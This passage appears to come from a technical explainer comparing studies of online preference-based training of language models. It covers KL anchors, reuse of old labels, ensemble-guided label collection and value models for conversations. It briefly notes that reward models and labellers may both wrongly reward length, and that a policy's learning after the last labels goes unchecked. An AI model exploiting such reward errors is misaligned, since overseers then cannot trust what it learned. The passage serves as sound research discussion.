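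This difference probably explains why the two studies seem to disagree about anchors. Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when each policy continued from the last one. Asghari and colleagues' policy never restarted, and its KL penalty measured distance from a moving average of its own recent weights. Such an anchor limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model. Christiano gave limiting speed as the purpose of the penalty, and here labels arrive often enough for that to work.

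Labels from earlier rounds, which were given to responses from weaker policies, also remain in the dataset. The pooled responses therefore come from many sources, as in the public preference datasets. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the old labels does not harm the reward model and that discarding them is worse.

Collecting new labels doesn't correct every error. If all 100 small networks wrongly reward length, they won't disagree about it, so the information-directed scheme will collect labels on other comparisons. And if the labellers prefer long answers, their new labels will contain the same error. Experiments that use one simulator both to label and to evaluate answers can't detect this second problem.

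Training after the last batch of labels faces the full offline problem, because nobody will check what the policy learns from then on before release. A developer who encouraged exploration while collecting labels therefore has reason to be cautious in the final round of training. None of these studies tests a switch from exploration to caution.

These studies also deal almost entirely with single replies. A label on a whole conversation doesn't show which replies made it good or bad, and Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a value model that predicts future rewards. Errors in its predictions for later turns could spread back to those for earlier turns, as in offline reinforcement learning, until new conversations correct them.
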